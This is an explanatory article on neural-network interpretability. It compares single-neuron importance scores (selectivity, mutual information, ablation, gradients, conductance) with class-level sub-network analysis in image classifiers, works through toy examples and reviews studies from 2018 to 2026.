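# Single neurons or sub-networks: what each level of analysis can explain about a neural network's behaviour

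## The two levels of analysis and the claim that class pathways are neglected

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small computing elements, called neurons or units, arranged in layers between an input and an output. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples with known answers until the network's outputs are close to those answers. Nobody decides in advance what a neuron in the middle of the network will compute, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

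Much of that work has used image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into fixed categories, called classes. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, has 1,000. A picture enters the network as pixel values. The hidden layers, between input and output, transform it step by step. The last layer has one neuron per class, whose activation is that class's score. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

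Most of these classifiers are convolutional. A convolutional neuron is a filter, a small block of weights (often 3 by 3 pixels wide) that the network applies at every position in the image. This produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each position. Because each filter produces exactly one channel (*Artificial Neural Networks generated by Low Discrepancy Sequences*, 2021), researchers often count a whole channel as one neuron, as Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) do explicitly in *Granular Concept Circuits*. But Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, use "neuron" for each single element of the map.

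### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose that a network sorts pictures of three pixels, one above the other, into "lit at the top" and "lit at the bottom". It has three inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, the same shape as a worked example in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), though the weights here are invented. Write T, M and B for the brightness of the top, middle and bottom pixel. Then:

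- hidden neuron h1 = ReLU(T + M − B)
- hidden neuron h2 = ReLU(B + M − T)
- score for "top" = 2 × h1 − h2
- score for "bottom" = 2 × h2 − h1 + 1

A picture with brightness 3, 1, 0 gives h1 an activation of 4 and h2 an activation of 0. The "top" score is 8 and the "bottom" score is −3, so the network correctly answers "top".

Ablation means holding a neuron's activation at a fixed value, usually zero and sometimes its average, whatever the input. The effect on the output is a measure of how much the neuron mattered. Doing this to each hidden neuron in turn gives the following scores:

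| Picture (T, M, B) | Intact network | h1 held at zero | h2 held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 (lit at the top) | top 8, bottom −3 | top 0, bottom 1: wrong answer | top 8, bottom −3 |
| 0, 1, 3 (lit at the bottom) | top −4, bottom 9 | top −4, bottom 9 | top 0, bottom 1: still right |

Without h1, the network misclassifies the picture lit at the top and handles the other exactly as before. Without h2, it still classifies both pictures correctly, but the "bottom" score for the second one falls from 9 to 1. h2 therefore seems unimportant on these two pictures if we count only correct answers, even though removing it changes the scores. An importance score, which is a number for how much a neuron matters, always depends on what the researcher measures and on which inputs.

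A sub-network is a chosen set of neurons together with the connections between them. One candidate sub-network for the "top" class here consists of the three inputs, h1 and the "top" output, with four of the network's ten connections. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "pathway" for a sub-network of this kind, a union of paths that connect the input to the output. A path is a single chain, such as T to h1 to "top", and the small network has twelve. The number of paths multiplies with every layer. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) counts about 10^28 in a network with 784 inputs and twelve layers of 128 neurons, which is small by current standards. Nobody can read through them all, so any account of a pathway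 involves some rule for leaving out most of the network.

Researchers usually write such a choice as a mask, a list with one number for each neuron, and the network multiplies each neuron's activation by its number. The mask (1, 0) keeps h1 and removes h2, and ablating one neuron is the same as applying a mask with a single zero. A mask can also apply to the weights. Here it would have ten entries and could cut one of a neuron's connections while keeping the others. When the entries can take values between 0 and 1, which reduce a neuron's activation without removing it, researchers often use the term "gates".

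### Alqahtani's claim

*Network Pathway Extraction Focusing on Object Level* (Ali Alqahtani, *Eng*, 2023) proposes a method for finding the pathway of a class by first identifying important neurons and then their influential connections. Alqahtani justifies the method by arguing that most techniques for measuring the importance of neurons identify important neurons effectively, but focus on understanding the network's mechanism and give "limited attention towards tracking the pathway of a given class" and towards analysing behaviour at the level of a sub-network.

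The claim is about where researchers have focused their attention. The words "most" and "limited" allow for exceptions, so one earlier paper on class pathways would not refute it. Alqahtani also does not say that scores for single neurons are wrong.

He gives three examples of neuron-level research. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) compute how much of a prediction flows through a given hidden neuron. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablate neurons and compare the damage with how strongly each neuron favours one class. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) train convolutional networks to classify and translate text and ask which pieces of language each neuron represents.

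Na and colleagues first collect the training sentences that give a neuron its highest average activation. They break those sentences into phrases, words and morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), then feed the network each fragment repeated as an artificial sentence, such as "the ball the ball the ball". The resulting activation is the fragment's degree of alignment with the neuron, and the three best-aligned fragments become the neuron's label. One neuron in their translation examples aligned best with "legal", "law" and "legislative". Alqahtani describes this as using the highest mean activation to measure the importance of neurons. That description is loose, because Na and colleagues use mean activation to select sentences, and the alignment score measures what a neuron responds to, not how much the network's output would suffer without the neuron.

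Alqahtani acknowledges research on sub-networks. He cites *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), in which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin repeatedly pruned networks and found sub-networks with test accuracy comparable to the original's. He also cites Oron Ashual and Lior Wolf, who in 2019 built a composite network that separates out a sub-network for each class during training. In his view, both methods reveal sub-networks only indirectly, the first by discarding unimportant parts and the second by training separate branches.

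### Size of unit and scope

Alqahtani's claim combines two complaints. The first is that researchers studied single neurons when they should also have studied sub-networks. The second is that they tried to understand the whole network and neglected the individual class. His own method changes both the size of the unit studied and the range of behaviour explained, but a researcher can change either without the other.

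The surveys of the field already treat them apart. Räuker and colleagues sort methods by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, sub-networks or the internal representations of a layer. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, have a separate dimension for how much of the input space an explanation covers. It runs from local (a single prediction) through semi-local (a group of similar inputs) to global (the network as a whole), and a class fits most naturally in the middle. The vocabulary is a trap, however. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, first use "scope" for the contrast between local and global explanations and a few pages later for the part of the network under study, so that a neuron has narrow scope and a circuit broad scope. ("Circuit" is the usual word for a sub-network in research on language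 models, where the job is generally a task and not a class.)

Results for the same unit can differ greatly depending on whether they cover all classes or just one. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, to recognise 365 kinds of place, then removed one neuron that responded strongly to beds. Accuracy over all classes went from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23%.

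Sub-networks come in the same range of scopes. Frankle and Carbin looked for one that could perform the whole network's task. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for one per class. They used VGG-16, another convolutional classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each class, they kept every filter in the lower layers and selected about a tenth of the filters in each of the last six convolutional layers. This left a smaller network for deciding whether a picture belongs to that class. Khakzar and colleagues, building on earlier work on routing paths for individual inputs, select the neurons that contribute most to the network's response to a single picture.

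| | All behaviour | One class | One input |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One neuron** | Morcos and colleagues: loss of overall performance when a neuron is ablated | Zhou and colleagues: accuracy lost on each class when a neuron is ablated | Dhamdhere and colleagues: how much of one prediction flows through a neuron |
| **Sub-network** | Frankle and Carbin: a pruned network that matches the original's accuracy | Yu and colleagues: the filters needed to recognise one class | Khakzar and colleagues: the pathway behind the response to one picture |

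Some measures fit more than one cell. Dhamdhere and colleagues also average their score over the pictures of one class, which moves it a column to the left. Liu and colleagues define a contribution for a single path. They sum these contributions to measure a neuron or any larger part, and can widen the scope by averaging the result over any number of inputs. Ablation effects can't always be added this way, because the damage from removing two neurons together may not equal the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

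Newer work also shows that the two complaints don't always go together. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of a general-purpose audio model, analyses neurons but relates them to classes. It compares the effect of switching off 26 neurons shared by the classes "classical" and "jazz" with the effect of switching off 26 random neurons. Kwon and colleagues share Alqahtani's dissatisfaction with studying neurons in isolation, but their objection on scope is nearly the opposite of his. They fault earlier circuit methods for focusing too closely on what is relevant to the class, and for one picture labelled "scoreboard" they extract 17 separate circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

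### What each level has to explain

People who study a network's internals want different things from an explanation, and they should choose their unit of analysis accordingly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several questions that are easy to confuse.

One question is where the network represents something. In the small example, h1 has a high activation when the light is at the top, which is enough to call it a detector of light at the top. Na and colleagues ask this question about words and phrases. Neuron-level methods suit it well if the thing of interest corresponds to a single neuron, but it may not. Finding where something is represented also doesn't show whether the network uses it. Hu and colleagues note that language models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

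Finding out what a prediction depends on is a separate task, and it normally requires an intervention. Räuker and colleagues give the example of a neuron that seems to detect dogs. If it detects them reliably, and no other neuron does, then ablating it should make the network worse at recognising dogs. The same test works on a sub-network, except that many neurons are held at zero instead of one. The scores of Morcos and colleagues and of Dhamdhere and colleagues are meant to measure this dependence, and much of the research on class pathways also studies it.

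A further question is how the parts produce the result. In the small network, light at the bottom lowers the "top" score by reducing h1, which adds to that score, and by raising h2, which subtracts from it. Finding this arrangement requires following the connections and their signs; ablating h1 would not reveal it. Liu and colleagues cite a case from InceptionV1, a real image classifier, in which wheels low in the picture and windows above them excite a car detector, while the same features in reversed positions inhibit it. A list of the detector's inputs would need to include their signs and positions to explain how it detects cars.

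Sub-networks have the clearest advantage on this question because their definition includes the connections. But identifying a sub-network doesn't by itself answer the question. A binary mask records which neurons a method kept, but not what any of them does or how one affects the next. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat the choice of neuron, circuit or some other unit as a hypothesis about the behaviour, and to check it against the neighbouring levels. For instance, if a neuron looks selective, researchers can ask whether the rest of the population would still carry the same computation without it.

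## Scoring one neuron, for all classes and for one class

A score for a single neuron measures either what activates the neuron or how the neuron affects the network's output. Recording activations takes little compute, but measuring a neuron's effect by ablation requires a separate run over the test pictures for each neuron. Researchers would therefore like to estimate a neuron's importance from its activations. They have disagreed since 2018 about whether this works, and much of the disagreement arises because some measure the damage from ablation over all classes together, while others measure it for each class separately.

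### What a neuron responds to

The class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience, starts from a neuron's average activation on the test pictures of each class. For a convolutional neuron, the activation on one picture is the average over the whole channel. Call the highest class average "best" and the mean activation over all the other classes "rest". Then:

selectivity = (best − rest) / (best + rest)

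A neuron whose activity averages 6 on the class that activates it most and 2 on the others has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. The index is 0 if the neuron is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one. Scaling both averages by the same factor doesn't change the index, so averages of 0.06 and 0.02 also give 0.5.

The index undervalues some informative neurons. Suppose that a neuron is always on for five of ten classes and always off for the other five. Its selectivity is only 0.38, although its activity rules out half of the possible answers. Mutual information gives such a neuron credit. If T is the neuron's activation, sorted into a few bins, and Y is the class, then:

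mutual information = H(T) − H(T | Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula measures how much knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the activation. The measure is symmetrical, so it is also how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that two bins were enough for their networks. For ReLU neurons, the two bins are off and on.

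The same authors propose a third score, Kullback-Leibler selectivity. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares the neuron's activity on one class with its activity on all pictures, and the score is the largest divergence for any class. The three scores can rank the same neurons differently, as two invented neurons in a network with ten equally common classes show:

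| Neuron | Selectivity index | Mutual information | Kullback-Leibler selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| On for one class only | 1 | 0.47 bits | 3.32 bits |
| On for five classes | 0.38 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the one-class neuron's mutual information would fall to about 0.01 bits, while its Kullback-Leibler selectivity would rise to almost 10 bits.

Mutual information covers all classes at once, whereas each of the two selectivity scores describes a single class without recording which one. Amjad and colleagues point out that if one class is very easy to recognise, every neuron in a layer may reach its highest Kullback-Leibler selectivity on that class. Ranking the neurons by this score then doesn't show how well they separate the other classes. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by computing each neuron's selectivity index separately for every class, though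 they use the highest value when they need a single number.

None of these scores is calculated from the network's output. In the three-pixel network of the previous section, h1 has an activation of 4 on the picture lit at the top and 0 on the one lit at the bottom, and h2 has the reverse. Both neurons therefore have a selectivity of 1, but ablating h1 causes a wrong answer and ablating h2 does not.

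### What a neuron does to the output

Ablation directly measures a neuron's effect on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues set the neuron's weights and bias to zero, run the held-out pictures through the network again, and compute how far accuracy falls. The overall accuracy drop is the fall in the percentage of all pictures that the network classifies correctly. The class accuracy drop is the fall for pictures of one class, so each neuron in a network with 365 classes has 365 class drops. When every class has the same number of test pictures, the overall drop is the average of the class drops.

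Using gradients is an alternative that needs less computation. The gradient of a class's score with respect to a neuron's activation measures how fast the score would change if the activation rose slightly. *Choose Your Neuron* (Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2018) averages this gradient over all positions in the channel and uses the result as an importance score. A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives every neuron's score for one picture and one class.

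A gradient measures the effect of slightly increasing a neuron's activation, which can differ from the effect of removing the neuron. In the three-pixel network, h2 is inactive on the picture lit at the top, so ablating it changes nothing, but its gradient for the "top" score is still −1.

Gradient scores are computed for single pictures, but they can be stable enough to describe a class. Selvaraju and colleagues computed them on 10,000 random pictures for the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on photographs of animal species. They compared the pictures' scores by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.817 between pictures of the same class and 0.076 between different classes.

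They suggest that this stability comes partly from the ReLU. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradients stay exactly the same as long as no neuron switches on or off, and two pictures of one class are more likely to fall in the same linear region. The low figure across classes needs more caution. The next step of their method scores each picture for its own class. If they did the same here, pictures from different classes were scored on different outputs, and part of the contrast comes from that difference rather than from the pictures.

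Conductance, the score that Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, adds up a neuron's contribution along a path of pictures. The path starts at a neutral baseline, such as a black picture, and brightens every pixel in proportion until it reaches the real picture. At each small step, the calculation multiplies the change in the neuron's activation h by the gradient of the class score F with respect to h. In the limit of very small steps, with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real picture, the sum becomes:

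conductance of h = ∫ (∂F/∂h) × (dh/dα) dα

For a picture with brightness 1, 3, 1, both hidden neurons in the three-pixel network have an activation of 3, and the "top" score is 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. Relative to a black picture, where the "top" score is 0, h1 has a conductance of 6 and h2 has a conductance of −3. The conductances of a complete layer always add up to the full change in the score, which here is 3.

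Here the conductances equal the changes that ablation would cause, because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons. In a deeper network the two can differ. Conductance also differs from the gradient at the real picture, because it is calculated along a path. If a class score has levelled off by the end of the path, the gradient there is zero, even though the neuron may have contributed much of the score earlier on.

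| Score | What it measures | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | Preference for the favourite class over the rest | One class, though often used to rank neurons for the whole network |
| Mutual information | What the activation reveals about the class | All classes |
| Kullback-Leibler selectivity | How unusual the activity is on the most distinctive class | One class |
| Gradient | Change in a class score per small change in activation | One input and one class |
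| Conductance | Share of the change in a class score between baseline and picture | One input and one class, or a whole class after averaging |
| Overall accuracy drop | Loss over all test pictures after ablation | The network |
| Class accuracy drop | Loss over one class's test pictures after ablation | One class |

### Whether selective neurons are important

Morcos and colleagues compared the first score in this table with the damage from ablation. They used a network with two hidden layers for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. A residual network, or ResNet, has extra connections that let signals skip over layers. They ablated one neuron at a time by holding it at zero, treating a whole channel as one neuron, and recorded the change in test loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers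 over all classes.

Ablating more selective neurons did not generally do more damage. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had little effect when ablated. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective neurons tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, ablating selective channels did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Mutual information gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods built on highly selective single neurons "may be misleading".

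In their reply, Zhou and colleagues accept these results but measure damage to single classes as well as to overall accuracy. They ablated neurons in AlexNet and in an 18-layer ResNet, each trained on ImageNet and on Places, which covers 365 kinds of place. Their leading example is the bed neuron described earlier. Removing it lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points overall, but by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms.

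The two figures are consistent because the overall figure is an average over 365 equally large classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Adding the loss for bedrooms brings the total to 0.10 points, about half of the observed drop. Even if removing a neuron took one class from 100% to zero, the average would fall by only 0.27 points.

Other neurons behaved like the bed neuron. Ablating one that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on places, more than half of the neurons, when ablated individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while none lowered the network's overall accuracy by as much as one point. When losses were measured by class, more selective neurons had a larger maximum class accuracy drop, which is the loss in the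 class most affected. Zhou and colleagues call this correlation negative because they plot losses as negative numbers.

The largest drop among 365 classes will look impressive even if the neuron has no special role, because the measurements are noisy. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which are mixtures of many neurons' activations. Removing these caused smaller maximum class drops than removing actual neurons, so picking the worst class does not fully explain the pattern.

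It is easier to tell that a neuron matters to some class than to tell which class. Zhou and colleagues used three copies of AlexNet to train a simple classifier that predicts, from a neuron's selectivity values, which class is most damaged by removing that neuron. When tested on two other copies, it was right for 38% of the neurons, which is far better than a uniform random guess among 365 classes. The class a neuron is most selective for is therefore an unreliable label for its role.

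The averaging argument is also weaker for the original experiments. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so a loss of 23 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to notice. Zhou and colleagues ran no tests on either dataset. Their results show that overall accuracy can hide large class-specific effects when there are hundreds of classes, but don't explain why selectivity and damage were so weakly related on MNIST, or why the relation was negative on CIFAR-10.

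### The trouble with ranking all layers together

Amjad and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the mixing of neurons from different layers. In most of the networks they examined, neurons in deeper layers were more selective and carried more information about the class. But ablating neurons in shallow layers did more harm, because deeper neurons depend on them and many of the deeper neurons seemed redundant. Ranking all neurons together can therefore show that ablating selective neurons does little damage, even if selective neurons are the more important ones within every layer.

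Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Suppose that three neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that ablating them lowers performance by 5, 6 and 7 points. Three neurons in a later layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and ablating them lowers performance by 1, 2 and 3 points. The rank correlation between selectivity and the drop in performance is 1 within each layer, but −0.54 across all six neurons.

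To test this in real networks, Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer, on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each setting, they averaged the results over 35 or 50 networks with different starting weights. They ranked the neurons by each score and removed them cumulatively, starting from the bottom or the top of the ranking, because removing a single neuron often has no visible effect.

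When neurons from both hidden layers of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random. The effect was severe in networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. Nearly all of the low-scoring neurons in those networks were in the first layer, so removing them took out much of that layer. When each layer was ranked separately in ReLU networks, removing neurons with high mutual information or high Kullback-Leibler selectivity generally did the most damage.

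There were exceptions. In the second layer of a FashionMNIST network, removing the neurons with low Kullback-Leibler selectivity was worse than removing random ones. The relation was also weak for networks that used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, in place of the ReLU, and for networks with batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations.

Batch normalisation matters because Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks. They also examined those networks layer by layer and found that the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came mostly from the early layers, while the later layers showed no relation between selectivity and importance. If Simpson's paradox were the whole explanation, the correlations within layers should have been positive. Mixing layers is an error and probably distorts many rankings, but it can't explain all of the original findings. The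 layer-by-layer results from fully connected networks may not carry over to convolutional ones, a question that Amjad and colleagues left for later work.

A further difficulty is that a neuron's importance score from ablation depends partly on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues used zero after finding that, in CIFAR-10 networks, holding a channel at its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero. Amjad and colleagues also used zero, but in a few of their networks the average did slightly less damage.

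### Networks trained to have fewer selective neurons

Ablation measures how a trained network performs without a neuron that was present throughout training, so it can't show whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing the training. They subtracted an extra term from the loss, α times the mean selectivity index of the network's neurons, excluding the output layer. Because training reduces the loss, a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it.

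An 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, reached 51.57% accuracy without the extra term. With α = −1, its mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and its accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was indistinguishable from the original. A 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its mean selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength, and at α = 5 the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy fell to about 25%.

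A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of neurons, which the index does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combination of activations with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty increased, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. So the penalty seems to have reduced selectivity in most of the network rather than just moving it into combinations of neurons.

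These experiments don't contradict Zhou and colleagues' result for the bed neuron, which concerns what one trained network relies on. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need such neurons to learn the task. A network trained without the penalty may depend on a single neuron to recognise youth hostels, even if a network trained differently recognises them without one. Leavitt and Morcos's accuracy figures also cover all classes together, so they don't show whether some classes lost accuracy when selectivity fell.

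Leavitt and Morcos (2020) go further in a separate position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argue that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks, and that researchers should study properties spread over many neurons. Yet the experiment they recommend is close to the class-by-class approach. If a network needs neurons that detect curves, they write, ablating those neurons should reduce accuracy on pictures that contain curves, such as those of round objects, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. They suggest then comparing that drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a combination of neurons that represents curves.

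Later work found a role for selective neurons early in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked 50-layer ResNets as they learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures). Over the next few epochs it fell in the first three of the network's four main blocks of layers but stayed high in the last. Penalising selectivity in the earlier blocks from the start of training made the network significantly worse, but penalising it only from the fifth epoch made little difference.

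Given this result, "unnecessary" is too strong a description of selective neurons in general. Leavitt and Morcos mostly applied their penalty throughout training and, on a smaller network and dataset, saw accuracy improve. The two results may differ because of the scale of the experiment or the strength and placement of the penalty.

Ranadive and colleagues also ablated neurons at different stages of training. In the first three blocks, removing the most selective neurons always did less damage than removing random ones, though the gap was smaller early in training. In the last block, removing the most selective neurons did more damage at every stage. Depth therefore explains some but not all of the conflict between earlier studies. The clearest examples of important selective neurons come from the last convolutional layers, but Morcos and colleagues, who removed neurons one at a time from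 a network of the same type, found no relation between selectivity and damage in the later layers.

### Small groups of neurons for each class

If single neurons have large effects on particular classes, a handful of them might account for most of a network's ability to recognise one class. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on the 365 kinds of place.

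They first gave each channel a label. For every picture, they marked the regions where the channel's activation was in its top 1%, and used a separate model to mark the regions showing each of 1,825 concepts, such as snow or heads. For each concept, they divided the area where the two markings overlapped by the total area the markings covered, and they labelled the channel with the concept that had the highest ratio. One channel matched airplanes, although "airplane" was not among the network's classes. A threshold on that channel's activation also separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

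Next, Bau and colleagues ablated each channel and recorded how much accuracy fell for each class. They measured class accuracy by how well the network tells one class from all the others in a balanced test, where guessing scores 50%. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with the 23-point loss on youth hostels, which comes from a choice among all 365 classes. They ranked channels on the training pictures and measured the combined effect of removing several channels on held-out pictures, which guards against picking channels that look important by chance.

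For ski resorts, the four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's results after removing different groups were:

| Channels removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
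| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same pattern held across the network. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

These results are stronger evidence for class-specific organisation than any single neuron provides, because they include the reverse test. Keeping only the 20 channels in that layer preserves most of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. But these channels are not reserved for ski resorts. With 20 channels for each of 365 classes and only 512 channels in the layer, each channel must appear in about 14 of the lists on average. Bau and colleagues found that the channels that matched a concept most closely tended to be important to many classes. A snow detector is useful for recognising ski resorts and other snowy places, so it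 makes more sense to describe it by its concept than by one class.

### Recent work on large weights

In the newest study of importance in image classifiers, *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (July 2026), Chen, Yin and colleagues asked whether the parts of a network with the largest weights matter most. The title is misleading for readers of the earlier debate, because "neuron" here means a single weight, which is one connection between neurons. The paper states this clearly and treats the ablation of whole neurons as a complementary line of research.

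They used three convolutional networks, LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. They ranked every weight by its absolute size and, separately, by the accuracy lost when they set it to zero. The top 10% of the two rankings overlapped by only about 25%. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so a weight's size is only a weak guide to its importance. They warn that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, so this comparison is most reliable for LeNet.

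Disturbing many large weights at once had a much greater effect. Adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of weights in ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. When Chen and colleagues removed the largest 10% and retrained the rest, accuracy did not recover. Most of the lasting loss of accuracy came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. Chen and colleagues give no variance estimates, and they acknowledge that removing so many large weights may leave the network with too little capacity.

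Weight size had looked more useful for whole neurons. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a neuron's absolute weights was related to both the overall accuracy drop and the maximum class accuracy drop. Both findings can be true, because the sum over a filter may be informative even when its individual weights are not. The 2026 experiments don't test the class-level relation, because they measure importance only by accuracy over all classes.

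*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), the audio-model study described earlier, does connect neurons to classes, by ablating neurons that two musical genres share. Current studies therefore still differ in scope, as the two sides did in 2018, and a study's results about "important" neurons are hard to interpret without knowing whether it measured accuracy over all classes or for one class.

### How far neuron-level research neglected classes

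Several studies had examined individual classes before Alqahtani wrote in 2023 that methods for finding important neurons had paid limited attention to the pathway of a given class. Alqahtani's criticism is therefore hard to defend as a claim about classes alone. Zhou and colleagues measured the damage to each class in 2018. Selvaraju and colleagues computed a separate importance score for each class and used such scores to build classifiers for species the network had never seen, working from written descriptions. Bau and colleagues repeated their test of 20 channels for all 365 classes. Amjad and colleagues also describe experiments by Meyes and colleagues that distinguished neurons with general effects from neurons with class-specific ones in a small MNIST network.

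The complaint is more justified as a description of how researchers measured damage. The debate was about class selectivity, which is defined by classes, but much of it relied on accuracy or loss over all classes. The main experiments by Morcos and colleagues, Amjad and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos, and Ranadive and colleagues all used these overall measures. They recorded in detail which classes a neuron responded to, but did not report which classes the network classified less accurately without it.

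Alqahtani's description fits his three examples unevenly. It fits Morcos and colleagues best, because they judged importance by the network's overall performance. It fits Dhamdhere and colleagues poorly, because conductance starts from the score of one class and so takes classes into account directly. Na and colleagues are a weak example because their alignment score, as noted earlier, doesn't measure importance to the output. Some of their networks also translated text, a task with no classes of the relevant kind.

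All three methods do lack a pathway, as do the class-level studies that count against Alqahtani's argument. A drop in class accuracy is one number for one neuron. The 20 channels for ski resorts all lie in one layer, and the experiment leaves every earlier layer intact, so it doesn't identify which earlier neurons activate the snow detector. Gradients and conductance are calculated through the network's connections, but the result is again one number per neuron, which doesn't show the pathway.

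## What single-neuron scores miss when neurons act together

A neuron's ablation score measures the effect of removing that neuron from an otherwise intact network. The effect could be different if other neurons were missing too. If two neurons do the same job, the network can lose either one without harm, so both seem unimportant. If a job needs both neurons, losing either one ruins it, so each seems responsible for the whole job.

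### Two neurons and four subsets

Suppose we can remove only two neurons, A and B, from a network. Let V be the network's performance, from 0 if it fails to 1 if it does its task perfectly. V(AB) is the performance with both neurons present, V(A) with only A, V(B) with only B and V(none) with neither. A and B are interchangeable if the network succeeds whenever at least one is present, and jointly required if it succeeds only when both are. For comparison, the table also includes a case where each neuron independently contributes half of the performance and one where neither matters because the rest of the network does the task.

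| Organisation | V(none) | V(A) | V(B) | V(AB) | Single ablation | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 each | 1/2 each | −1 |
| Jointly required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 each | 1/2 each | +1 |
| Independent halves | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 0 |
| Neither matters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 |

The single-ablation score for neuron A is V(AB) − V(B), the performance lost when A is removed and B is kept. If A and B are interchangeable, each scores 0, the same as a neuron that doesn't matter, even though removing both would break the network. If the network needs both, each scores 1, so their scores add up to 2 although the network has only 1 unit of performance to lose.

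The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among the players. Here it averages a neuron's contribution over every order in which the neurons could join the network. Neuron A contributes V(A) − V(none) if it joins first and V(AB) − V(B) if it joins second. These contributions are 1 and 0 if the neurons are interchangeable, and 0 and 1 if both are required, so A's Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases.

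To tell the two organisations apart by how A and B combine, we need the performance of all four subsets, or the interaction term calculated from them:

interaction = V(AB) − V(A) − V(B) + V(none)

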